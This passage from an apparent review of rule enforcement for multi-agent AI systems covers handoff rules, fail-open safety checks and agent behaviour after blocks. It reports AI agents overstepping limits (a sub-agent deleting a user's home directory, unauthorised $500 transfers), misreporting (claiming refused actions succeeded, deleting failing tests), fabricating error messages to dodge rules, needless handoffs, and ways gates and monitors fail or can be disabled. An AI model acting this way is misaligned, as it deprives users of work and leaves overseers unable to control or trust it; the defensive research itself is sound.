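Facts that change quickly are safest to check again when the action runs, in the system that carries it out. The accounting system could lock the spending total, test the cap, enter the order and release the lock, so that two orders never rely on the same total. But orders would have to queue, and an order may fail after a manager has spent six minutes approving it. The system could instead reserve the 62,000 euros while the manager decides, but this might block other orders by holding money that the company never spends. Neither method works on a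 supplier's website, where the company can't lock the price.

Looking up permissions for every order creates a different problem, because a gate that fails closed stops purchasing whenever the supplier registry is down.

Rules in the agent's context need protection from compaction. Chen's method, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately and restores them word for word after every summary. It reduced violations from 30 per cent to zero in the main experiment. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, under 0.5 per cent of the length at which compaction normally starts. The agents also completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was only in the conversation.

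Pinning works only for rules that the software can extract verbatim, and a pinned rule can still go out of date. Chen points out that a model can't reliably tell a genuine update in the conversation from a forged one, so the operator needs a separate channel for changes. The model also still has to obey the rule, and in Ying and colleagues' file-recovery task, three of the five models mostly didn't.

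A gate outside the context avoids these problems for the 50,000-euro limit. It is harder to use for instructions that users give as they go, such as Yue's request to wait, because something has to turn each one into a predicate first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the language models that did this recorded cancellations almost perfectly. But when the user removed a prerequisite, the smaller model recorded the change correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Such an error can leave the gate blocking a step the user has just allowed.

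## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

A workflow can break a company's rule even when every agent in it obeys its own rules. Suppose the purchasing agent hands a request for 100 laptops to a sourcing agent, which compares suppliers and places orders. The purchasing agent's gate holds unapproved orders above 50,000 euros, while the sourcing agent's gate checks only that the supplier is on the approved list. The sourcing agent orders the laptops from an approved supplier for 62,000 euros. The purchasing agent's gate never ran because that agent never called create_po. An audit of either agent against its own specification would find nothing wrong.

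### Four cross-agent failures

Besanson names four failures that occur only between agents. The laptop order is an example of one of them, constraint laundering, in which a less constrained agent performs an act that the first agent's rules forbid. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the second agent may be unable to notice. In the *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) experiment, the subordinate agent receives only the instruction passed to it. The delegating agent may have split up the task, left out sensitive context or reworded the task's purpose.

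In authority escalation, a sub-agent's credentials allow it to do more than its caller is authorised to do. For example, an intern who may spend 500 euros asks for a 3,000-euro camera, and the sourcing agent orders it through an account that can spend 50,000. The accounting system checks the account and accepts the order. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from July 2026, in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. The agent had full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorised.

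Untrusted content can also enter through a sub-agent. The sourcing agent might read a web page with planted instructions and repeat them in its report, which the purchasing agent then trusts. Even an honest report can leave out a warning sign. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested this with a forged file that gave no source for its claim. A strong model that opened the file itself noted the missing source and almost never accepted the claim. When a weaker sub-agent read the file, its report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases, and the strong model accepted the claim 75 times. Delegating to an equally strong sub-agent caused no extra errors. The experiment didn't control what each report included, so it doesn't prove that the missing warning caused the strong model to accept the claim.

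The last failure is attribution dilution, where the record no longer shows who authorised what. After three handoffs, a log may show that the sourcing agent placed an order, but not that an intern asked for it. Besanson proposes keeping the trace as a tree, with each agent's entries attached to the handoff that started them. Every entry lists the chain of people and agents, the tool, the authority in force and the result of each check.

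Such a record helps only if agents can't falsify it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one of them, a sub-agent could forge the label that identifies a message's sender. All three accepted a forged record as a user's message when they resumed a session, though planting the record requires write access to the user's files.

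### Passing rules and authority down the chain

Besanson proposes three rules for handoffs.

1. **Inheritance.** A sub-agent takes on the constraints of the agent that calls it, in addition to its own. If any agent's hard constraint forbids an action, the software blocks it.
2. **Intersection of authority.** A sub-agent may do only what every person and agent above it may also do. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the person who made the request and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the agent *k* handoffs later, then

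   authority at depth *k* = authority(*p*<sub>0</sub>) ∩ authority(*p*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ authority(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>).

3. **Evaluation at the deepest capable level.** If the sub-agent lacks the information to test an inherited rule, the software tests it at the lowest level that has the information. A low level is best because it is close to the action, so the facts have less time to change.

For example, an employee may order office equipment for up to 20,000 euros. The purchasing agent may order anything up to 50,000 euros from approved suppliers, and the sourcing agent may order from any European supplier. The intersection of these permissions is office equipment for up to 20,000 euros from approved European suppliers. Another agent in the chain can only narrow this, and if nothing is left, the workflow stops. But the accounting system must apply the authority that comes with the request.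 If it checks only the sourcing agent's account, the intersection has no effect.

Taken literally, the formula also blocks orders that a manager has approved, because nothing further along the chain can raise the employee's limit of 20,000 euros. Besanson has a separate rule for actions involving several people. By default, all of them must have authority, though a company can declare that any one is enough, for instance in an emergency. This doesn't solve the problem, because the formula still limits the result to what the employee has authority to do. The company would have to define that authority as "up to 20,000 euros, or more with a manager's approval".

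Inherited checks also take time. An agent three levels down may have to evaluate rules from every level above it. If it can't finish in the time allowed, Besanson requires it to refuse the task, because skipping a check would be a silent failure.

### A budget that the sourcing agent cannot see

Suppose the company forbids orders that exceed the department's remaining budget, currently 70,000 euros. The purchasing agent can look up this figure, but the sourcing agent can't, because finance doesn't want an agent that negotiates with suppliers to have access to it.

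| Rule | Can the purchasing agent's gate test it? | Can the sourcing agent's gate test it? | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is on the approved list | Yes | Yes | Sourcing agent |
| Orders above 50,000 euros have approval | Yes | Yes | Sourcing agent |
| The order fits the remaining budget | Yes | No | Purchasing agent |

If the software simply dropped the budget rule at the handoff, the sourcing agent's trace would show that every check had passed.

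Besanson's procedure tests such a rule one level up, before the handoff. But nobody has chosen a supplier yet, so the purchasing agent's gate has the budget but no price to compare with it. The company could handle this in two ways.

The sourcing agent could send its proposed order back to the purchasing agent, whose gate would compare 62,000 with 70,000 and allow it. Each order would then need an extra exchange and would have to queue, as it would for the daily spending cap. The sourcing agent would also learn something about the budget whenever the gate refused an order.

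Alternatively, the purchasing agent could give the sourcing agent a fixed allowance. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that start other agents, does this with a limited resource it calls fuel. A parent lends fuel to a child, and the loan returns to the parent when the child is retired. The runtime blocks any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. It also refuses to start a child with permissions its parent lacks.

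Allowances prevent overspending but can cause false blocks. Suppose the purchasing agent allots 40,000 euros for laptops to one sourcing agent and 30,000 for monitors to another. If the laptops cost 42,000 and the monitors 20,000, the software blocks the laptop purchase, although the total of 62,000 fits the budget.

Besanson's simulation had only one purchasing agent, so it did not test any of the rules for handoffs.

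### Constraint drift

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, describe a broader problem that they call constraint drift. A rule drifts when it was stated at the start but no longer governs the action that matters. They distinguish five kinds, which can overlap, and illustrate them with coding agents:

- **Memory drift:** a summary or stored note blurs the rule, so that "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
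- **Authority drift:** permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit the configuration of a live system.
- **Information-flow drift:** a secret key ends up in a message between agents.
- **Accountability drift:** the log records that an agent deleted a file but contains no evidence that anyone authorised it.
- **Utility-induced drift:** the agent deletes a failing test and then reports success.

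The paper mostly argues for these categories. Its one empirical study replays 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark on privacy leaks. Sensitive content appeared in the final output of 27.2 per cent of runs and in internal messages or shared memory in 68.8 per cent. A filter on the final output cut the output rate to 2.9 per cent but left the internal rate unchanged. Checking the internal channels as well cut the internal rate to 4.6 per cent.

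This shows that checking only the final answer misses most leaks. It doesn't show that a rule weakened along the way, because the replay measured where the content appeared, not whether the agents still had the rule. Li, Ma and colleagues also present the study as support for accountability drift, because the full set of checks wrote 19,916 audit records and runs with no defence wrote none. But that is exactly four records per run, so the total reflects how their program keeps logs. The study did not test memory drift, authority drift or utility-induced drift.

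To remedy this, they propose storing each rule outside the agents' conversation, with a version number, a scope and an expiry date, and checking critical actions against the current version. They acknowledge that this depends on software that can correctly work out an action's effects.

### What sub-agents inherit in deployed software

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents. Nine can start sub-agents, and those nine have no common rule for what a sub-agent inherits.

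| System | What limits a sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Hermes | Only tools its parent also has, minus six that are always blocked |
| Codex CLI | The parent's sandbox and execution policy, with a filtered set of tools |
| Mistral Vibe | The parent's stored permissions and hooks |
| OpenCode | The parent's prohibitions and its rules on outside directories |
| Claude Code | A list of 16 permitted tools for background workers |
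| Gemini CLI, OpenHands, Pi | Settings in the sub-agent's own definition |
| OpenClaw | Limits set for each session |

Hermes comes closest to Besanson's intersection, but only for the choice of tools. A tool list can also restrict less than it appears to. Claude Code's 16 tools include two that run shell commands. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenCode's planning sub-agent can't use the editing tools on most files but keeps access to the shell, which can also change files.

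In all 45 runs of the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder if and only if its parent could. This satisfies the rule that a sub-agent may do no more than its parent, but it provides no protection if the parent has too much access. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes Claude Code's sub-agents as having "independent permissions", which seems to contradict the test results. Both may be correct, because a sub-agent can be defined with its own permission mode.

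Operators often attach their own gates through hooks, which are programs that the agent software runs before a tool call. Hooks don't always run for sub-agents. In April 2026, a code change to a Java toolkit for GitHub's Copilot addressed this fault, under the title *Fix onPreToolUse and permission hooks not firing for sub-agent tool calls*. Until then, an operator's gate could have worked on the main agent but not on its sub-agents.

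A user of the code editor Cursor reported a related fault in *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*. The user's hook rewrote the instructions for a new sub-agent, but Cursor discarded the change without an error or warning, and the sub-agent received the original text. An operator who used such a hook to add the 50,000-euro rule to every handoff would believe the sub-agents had received it. These are individual bug reports, so they don't show how often sub-agents run without their parents' gates.

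### How often agents overstep after a handoff

There is little evidence on whether rules survive delegation, and most of it comes from the MasDrift benchmark. Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work but requires approval before other actions. In one task, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but may not pay anyone until the user approves, even though the payment tools are available throughout. The tasks contain no attacks, and in the basic runs no gate enforces the user's rule.

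Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with groups of peers, and with hierarchies in which supervisors pass work to the agents that use the tools. The table shows averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
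| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors barely increased the amount of completed work but raised the violation rate by 8 percentage points. The number of agents alone doesn't explain this, since groups of eight peers had few violations. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

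Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to rules lost in the handoffs. They used a language model to judge whether the rule had reached the agents that acted. By this measure, more than 70 per cent of the losses happened at the first handoff. But lost rules can't explain most of the violations. This table averages results across the four hierarchies they tested, one of which gave agents specialised roles.

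| Model | Tasks in which the rule was weakened or lost | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol supervising Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

With Qwen3.7 Plus, the judge found the rule intact after the handoff in at least nine in ten of the tasks with a violation. Either the agents broke a rule they had received, or the judge missed most of the losses. In a comparison with human labels, the judge had found 83 per cent of the losses, so errors at that rate would not explain the gap between violations and detected losses. Passing the rule on word for word might therefore prevent only a few of these violations.

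Lost rules better explain the violations when Sol supervises Nano. Sol often left the rule out when it restated the task. Even without the rule, workers running on Sol almost never took the reserved action, but workers running on Nano often did. As a result, this combination broke the rule more often than either model alone. It also appeals to companies, because the expensive model plans and the cheap one does most of the work. A company that tested only Sol would have seen violations in about 1 per cent of tasks.

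### Carrying permissions along or returning to the source

Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. In both, a separate language model reads the user's request and writes one rule for each tool. Each rule sets what the tool may be used on and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. Software then checks every tool call against these rules.

The first defence, called Source, keeps these rules outside the agents and checks each call against the original set. It reduced violations for every model but did not eliminate them, and it blocked at most 3.5 per cent of the calls that the work required. However, the researchers automatically approved every request for confirmation and did not count the resulting actions as violations. In practice, the result would also depend on how carefully people review those requests.

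The other defence, Chain, passes the rules along with the work. Each delegating agent may narrow them but not widen them, much as in Besanson's intersection. Chain eliminated violations, but it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of required calls and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents could not predict what the later work would need, so they narrowed the rules too far.

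This result is evidence against letting a language model decide how far to narrow permissions, but not against using the intersection. Software could compute the intersection from fixed permissions without asking the agents to narrow them further.

Some rules don't need to be passed from one agent to another. If the company puts the 50,000-euro check inside create_po, the check applies to the sourcing agent as well as the purchasing agent. The agent receiving the work must still inherit rules that depend on the particular request, such as the intern's 500-euro limit or an instruction to prepare an order without sending it.

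### Agents without a common superior

Besanson's procedure assumes an agent at the top that can hold the rules and test those that lower agents can't. A group of peers has no such agent, so Besanson adds a separate component that the peers must all consult before any action that crosses from one agent to another. Rules from different agents may also conflict, for example when one requires speed and another requires fresh data. Besanson wants the company to settle such conflicts in advance or refer them to a person, because nobody could audit a compromise the agents negotiated themselves.

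Besanson leaves open how to govern agents that belong to other organisations. Suppose the sourcing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. The company can route the conversation through a gateway that labels everything from outside with its origin, and it can require a manager's approval for large orders that rely on outside information. But it can't make the sales agent inherit a rule against passing the company's order volumes to a competitor. It also can't inspect the supplier's trace, so its own record ends with the message it sent. The company can put the rule in a contract, but none of its gates will run when the sales agent breaks it.

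## What happens when the check itself breaks or its verdict is not carried out?

The purchasing agent's gate can have the right rule and cover every route to a purchase but still stop nothing, because it has crashed or no other software acts on its verdict. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on whether the surrounding code then blocks orders or allows them.

### Errors that turn into permission

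*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model, for example to choose a tool or to judge whether an action is allowed. Language models inferred each call's requirements from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code, and then compared those requirements with what the code enforced. Human reviewers checked the results. At 128 of the places, in 30 systems, the program replaced a failed or invalid reply with a default or passed the failure on as a normal result.

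Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". But the code also returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if the program can't parse it, or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six return paths in the check's function allow the call. Two later guards would block the call if the check crashed, but they never do, because the function returns an ordinary "allow" instead of passing on the error.

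STORM, a research agent that writes articles, asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. It requests exactly "Yes." or "No." but rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". STORM therefore approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer, so the check fails open in these cases. If the request crashes, however, the check fails closed and STORM rejects the topic.

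Faults like these are common, but few of them led to demonstrable harm. Weng and colleagues counted 146 fail-open gaps and judged that 23 of them concerned outputs through which a bad reply could do damage. Fixing the gap itself would have made the damage harder to cause in only one of those 23. Their count covers all kinds of model calls, including ones that write summaries.

The study also shows why counting checks can mislead. Code checked something both before and after the model call in 82 per cent of the places, but only 5.3 per cent of the places met every requirement.

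### Checks that test nothing

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of broken checks in a working system. Wu runs a personal assistant based on OpenClaw, which has about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac and sends messages through WhatsApp and Discord. The system has 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks. The governance checks compare the system with its declared rules once a day and during software testing. They aren't gates, but a gate could break in the same ways.

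A vacuous check reports success without testing anything, and Wu's system had 67 of them. The program that ran the checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but these 67 had theirs in a field with a different name. For each of them, the program ran an empty piece of code, got no error and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until Wu discovered it when a new check kept passing after a deliberate violation of its rule.

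Another fault in the audit's summary was that it counted only checks with the status "fail" and left out those that had crashed, which had the status "error". The audit therefore reported that every rule held.

In another incident, an automated tool added a line to eight job scripts but left out an import the line needed, so the line crashed in all eight. A guard that failed open caught each crash and skipped the new validation step, while every test passed. A monitoring script also crashed on a malformed character and stayed down for seven days, because its alarm didn't work in the Mac's old command shell and nothing was checking that the script was running.

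The purchasing gate could fail like the 67 checks if an engineer renamed a field in its rules file. The gate would then evaluate an empty test for the 62,000-euro order and record "passed". Besanson's audit program would accept the result because the trace would show a check at the right point with a valid outcome.

### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

Wu collected every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automated indicators were green, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted these 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice.

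| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1, plus 6 lesser events | The dead monitoring script |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software swallowed the error or removed its cause | 5 | For two days an alert said only "502: Bad Gateway", when a provider's free quota had run out |
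| The system turned the error into plausible text | 4 | An invented news analysis |
| Someone missed an operating step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The invented analysis began with a faulty character in some scraped text. A request failed, and the error messages ended up where the next step expected notes. The language model wrote a confident piece about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

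Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a "task complete" note in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename that OpenClaw reserves. If that file has any content, the model is instructed to reply with a fixed code when nothing needs attention, and another component removes that code from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for those 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

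In the 60-day case, macOS was blocking a backup to an external disk. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction and returned nothing, and this empty result was recorded as normal. But Wu also calls this a 60-day investigation, so the operators must have known for at least part of that time that the backup was failing. The paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. A filter suppressed alerts during quiet hours, a monitor logged a warning without sending it to anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking.

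About 70 per cent of the silent failures came to light when a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output, such as a missing message or a shallow digest. Wu calls this figure qualitative and says it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Tests found almost none of the failures, but this is a selection effect, since a failure that a test caught would not have become a silent incident.

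The same selection affects Wu's best-known figure. Wu found that the governance audit, as it stood beforehand, could have prevented none of the first 15 incidents, though it could have given a partial warning in two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem. Wu concludes that audits don't predict new failures. But an incident entered the collection only if all automated indicators had stayed green, which excludes any that the audit had caught in advance and nearly guarantees a result of 0 out of 15.

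Wu also judged that the checks added after each incident would fully or partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. This figure avoids the selection problem, but it is the operators' opinion of their own repairs. One repair fixed a missing import in a single place, and the same mistake appeared in eight scripts two days later.

Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, classified the incidents without anyone independent. Claude had also helped to build the system, co-written the incident analyses and drafted the paper. Wu has published the incident reports and code, so others can check the counts. The collection leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, and some of those may have lasted longer than 60 days. The percentages describe one person's assistant and are a poor guide to other systems. The vacuous checks are better evidence, because they show that such a fault can last for months even when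 the system's owner is looking for silent failures.

### Verdicts that nothing carries out

A correct verdict has no effect if the software that runs the action doesn't check it. Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that denied a harmful click in every run of a test by Weng and colleagues. The code that carries out the clicks never checks the decision, and the attack succeeded in four out of five runs.

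Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, calls the failure to carry out a check's verdict the enforcement gap and tries to separate it from failures of detection. The chance of stopping a violation is *p*<sub>d</sub> × *p*<sub>e</sub>, where *p*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that a check flags the violation and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the chance that the software halts once it has a flag. If *p*<sub>e</sub> is zero, a better detector makes the log more accurate but doesn't stop any violations.

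Wang tested agents that write a plan, criticise it and revise it. In each run, Wang planted a harmful step in the plan and put it back after every revision. The agent's own criticism served as the audit. The experiment compared two settings that were identical except that the software only logged safety flags in one, while any flag halted the run in the other. Two language models judged whether the harmful goal had been achieved.

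| Test | Attacks that succeeded, flags only logged | Attacks that succeeded, flags halt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed control set, including open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| 50 tasks, range over five commercial models | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
| 200 tasks, same five models | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark by other researchers, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

When the software acted on the flags, it wrongly halted four of 250 harmless runs, all because the plan contained cautious wording such as "verify user permission before proceeding".

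Most of the AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded were against Grok-4, where they succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time even with halting switched on. In 87 per cent of Grok-4's runs, the program could not extract a flag because the model had hedged its criticism. The program treated these unclear verdicts as no objection.

The comparison shows how much an existing audit can prevent once software acts on it, but not how often deployed agents ignore their audits, because Wang had configured the software to ignore them in the first setting. For evidence about deployed agents, Wang relies on inspecting agent frameworks, including old versions of AutoGen and LangChain. In both, a developer has to write extra code to make a critic's warning stop the agent. Wang then simulated the two frameworks instead of running them. In the simulations, making the warning stop the agent reduced the share of attacks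 that succeeded from 74 to 24 per cent for AutoGen and from 83 to 31 per cent for LangChain.

The results also don't fit Wang's formula. It predicts that all attacks succeed when the software ignores every flag, but only 48.3 per cent did. With an estimated *p*<sub>d</sub> of 71 per cent, it predicts that at least 29 per cent succeed when the software acts on every flag, but only 10.8 per cent did. Wang presents both results as confirmation of the formula. More likely, many planted steps fail for other reasons, and an audit with several rounds has several chances to raise a flag. The comparison between the two settings doesn't depend on the formula.

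The paper's title overstates its evidence by presenting the enforcement gap as the mechanism behind failures in Emergence World, a simulation in which unsupervised agents fell into crime, starvation and enforced conformity. Wang ran no experiments in that simulation, and an appendix says the comparison is only an analogy.

Wang trained a small language model to decide whether unclear verdicts meant "halt". On artificial examples, attacks got past it in 0.71 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for a list of keywords and 2.63 per cent for the same model without the training. But on one type of unclear verdict, it halted every harmless run. If the program doesn't recognise the trained model's answer, it continues, which Wang calls "conservative".

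### Failing open or failing closed

The airline gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open so that a bug in a gate can't cause a new false block. That is reasonable in the study because the bookings were simulated and the tools would have carried out the call anyway without a gate. At a real airline, a gate that crashed on every call would provide no protection, and the only sign would be entries in an error log.

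*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter meant to keep confidential data out of coding agents' prompts, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns something unreadable or can't be reached. The paper's reason is that a leak can't be undone, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the developer.

Whether failing open or failing closed is cheaper depends on the harm of a miss and on how common forbidden actions are. A gate that is down can't distinguish risky orders from safe ones, so it has to allow or block them all. If one order in 1,000 is forbidden, then at the earlier costs failing open averages 2 euros per order and failing closed about 20. If a miss costs 100,000 euros, failing open averages 100 euros per order, so failing closed is cheaper.

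This calculation assumes that both kinds of outage last equally long, which they probably don't. Suppose the company places six orders an hour, eight hours a day. If the broken gate blocks everything, employees complain, an engineer repairs it within an hour, and the outage costs about 120 euros. If it allows everything and nobody notices for seven working days, 336 orders go through unchecked, at an expected cost of 672 euros. Failing open would cost only 12 euros if an alert brought the engineer within an hour, so the case for it depends on having that alert.

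It also depends on crashes being unrelated to the orders' content. A gate that times out on very long orders would let those unusual orders through unchecked. Anyone who learned which input crashes the gate could disable it whenever they liked.

Failing closed can be dangerous too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control layer for robots that fails closed by default, but warns that halting everything may itself cause failures in time-critical work. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a robot whose checker breaks is not allowed to continue its mission, but a few emergency actions with their own narrow rules can remain available, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help.

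Software agents can divide actions by risk in a similar way. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when a check takes too long. Lower-risk actions may go ahead if the system logs them and alerts someone. Repeated timeouts put the whole deployment into a restricted mode. The company could likewise let orders for office supplies through during an outage and hold everything above 1,000 euros.

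Whichever rule applies, the record should show that the check gave no verdict. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes a separate status, "unevaluated", for actions without a verdict. Counting them as compliant overstates the system's reliability, and counting them as violations understates it. The paper also notes that some software can only withhold a tool's result after the tool has run. If the purchasing gate worked that way, setting it to fail closed would hide the order number from the agent, but the supplier would already have the order.

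### When the managers can't keep up

An escalation can also end without a verdict, because the person who should give it is busy. The two managers in Besanson's example can decide at most twenty cases an hour, at six minutes each. If cases arrive at random and decision times vary widely around the average, the standard formula for a queue with two reviewers gives

average wait = 6 × *ρ*² / (1 − *ρ*²) minutes,

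where *ρ* is utilisation, the share of the managers' time that the cases take up. At 8.4 cases an hour, *ρ* is 0.42 and the average wait is 1.3 minutes. The table also shows how many cases would still be undecided ten minutes after arriving, counting both the wait and the manager's own decision time.

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before a manager starts | Undecided after ten minutes |
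|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | 42% | 1.3 minutes | 26% |
| 12 | 60% | 3.4 minutes | 36% |
| 15.8 | 79% | 10.0 minutes | 56% |
| 18 | 90% | 25.6 minutes | 75% |

Above about 79 per cent utilisation, the average wait alone exceeds ten minutes. A company that looked only at workload might see no problem, because at that level managers still have about a fifth of their time free. Even at 42 per cent utilisation, where a typical case takes a little over seven minutes in all, a quarter of cases take more than ten, mainly because some decisions are slow. The formula assumes every case stays in the queue until someone decides it. If cases leave when they time out, waits at high utilisation are shorter than the table shows, but only because those cases go undecided.

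With the router's ten-minute limit and 79 per cent utilisation, the timeout rule would decide a large share of the cases and the managers would decide the rest. Besanson requires every such limit to expire while the action can still be prevented or reversed.

The software can refuse an order that the gate is holding by doing nothing. But Besanson also allows escalation after an action. Suppose a supplier allows free cancellation for ten minutes, and the post-action auditor flags an order that has just gone out. If nobody answers the escalation and the software does nothing, the order stands. To fail closed, the router has to send the cancellation itself before the ten minutes are up. A router that only marked the case "expired" would fail open, even if it were set to "deny on timeout".

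The log should also record timeouts separately from refusals by a person. If it records both as "refused", an overloaded queue will look the same as two managers who refuse many requests.

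## What does an agent do after it has been blocked?

A correct block stops one action, but the task remains unfinished and the agent keeps running. When the gate blocks the order for 62,000 euros, the employee still needs the laptops. What the agent does next determines whether the employee gets them, or at least learns why not.

### What the trace shows after a refusal

| What the purchasing agent does next | What the trace shows | How it looks to a reader of the agent's replies |
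|---|---|---|
| Asks a manager for approval, then orders | A block, an approval, a permitted order | Successful, correctly |
| Stops and gives the employee the reason | A block and no order | Unfinished |
| Stops and says nothing | A block and no order | Unclear |
| Requests the same order again | A series of identical blocks | Unfinished or unclear |
| Tells the employee that the order has gone out | A block and no order | Successful, wrongly |

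An agent may also look for another way to get the same result. If it finds one that no check covers, the gate's log ends with the correct refusal and has no record of the workaround.

The outcome in the first row does occur. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of an airline agent that tried to change a customer's flights without checking who the customer was. The same model, separately instructed to check each proposed step, rejected the call, citing the missing identity check. The agent apologised, asked for proof of identity and then made the change.

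The outcome in the last row occurred in Zhang and colleagues' procurement study, where the smaller model usually reported a refused booking as completed when it received no notice of the refusal. Comparing each reply with the trace would expose this, but someone who reads only the replies would think the booking had gone through.

Agents also give up when nothing has blocked them. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a retail agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 with no gate. When a customer wanted to exchange an item, the agent found the customer, order and product in 11 tool calls, then handed the case to a human without making the exchange. It handed 23 of the 114 retail tasks to a human, so an operator can't assume that a gate caused every unfinished task.

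### Seeing a problem and going ahead

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other differs in a single detail that makes it wrong to continue, such as a failed tool or two records that contradict each other. To pass the second task, the agent must stop and either tell the user that it is refusing or ask a question.

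Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks and 59.1 per cent of the flawed ones. The table shows what they did on the flawed tasks. "Acted" includes delivering a report that the agent should have withheld.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
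| Acted without any refusal | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but the most misleading. It was more common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, occurring in 10.1 and 8.6 per cent of the flawed tasks that asked for a change. Both models made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

On some tasks, the problem came to light only while the agent was working. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent carried on after a tool result had shown the problem. This figure covers only failures, so it isn't the rate at which agents ignore problems they see. The models may not always have recognised the problem, although some, as in the transfers, mentioned it before carrying on.

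A model that completed the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the paired version. Models were also no more likely to stop when the action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

In these tasks the agent had to stop on its own; no enforcement layer refused its calls. The closest case to a refused call is a failed tool, which the models handled correctly in an average of 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 28 per cent for contradictory evidence. A refusal is at least as explicit as a tool error, so agents may handle refusals better than the overall figures suggest.

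### When the rules leave no honest answer

An agent that accepts a block must still answer the person who made the request. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied what the agent says when its other rules forbid every true answer. The agent may invent an outside obstacle and present it as fact, which they call constraint-evasive fabrication.

They first saw this in a deployment test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. The agent could give out billing information only after the customer entered a one-time password. It also had to stay in its role, keep its rules secret and always try to help. It resisted several attempts to talk it out of the password check. Then the user wrote that the connection to the model would "die" unless it complied, and the agent replied with a Python error message. It sent two more, then resumed normal service when the user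 offered the password.

The messages have the form that a common Python library prints when a call keeps failing, which would suggest a real fault, but Rodríguez and colleagues say no such error existed in the system. Their memory addresses also contain the letter "w", which is not a hexadecimal digit. However, the test was uncontrolled, and the later experiments never reproduced a simulated crash.

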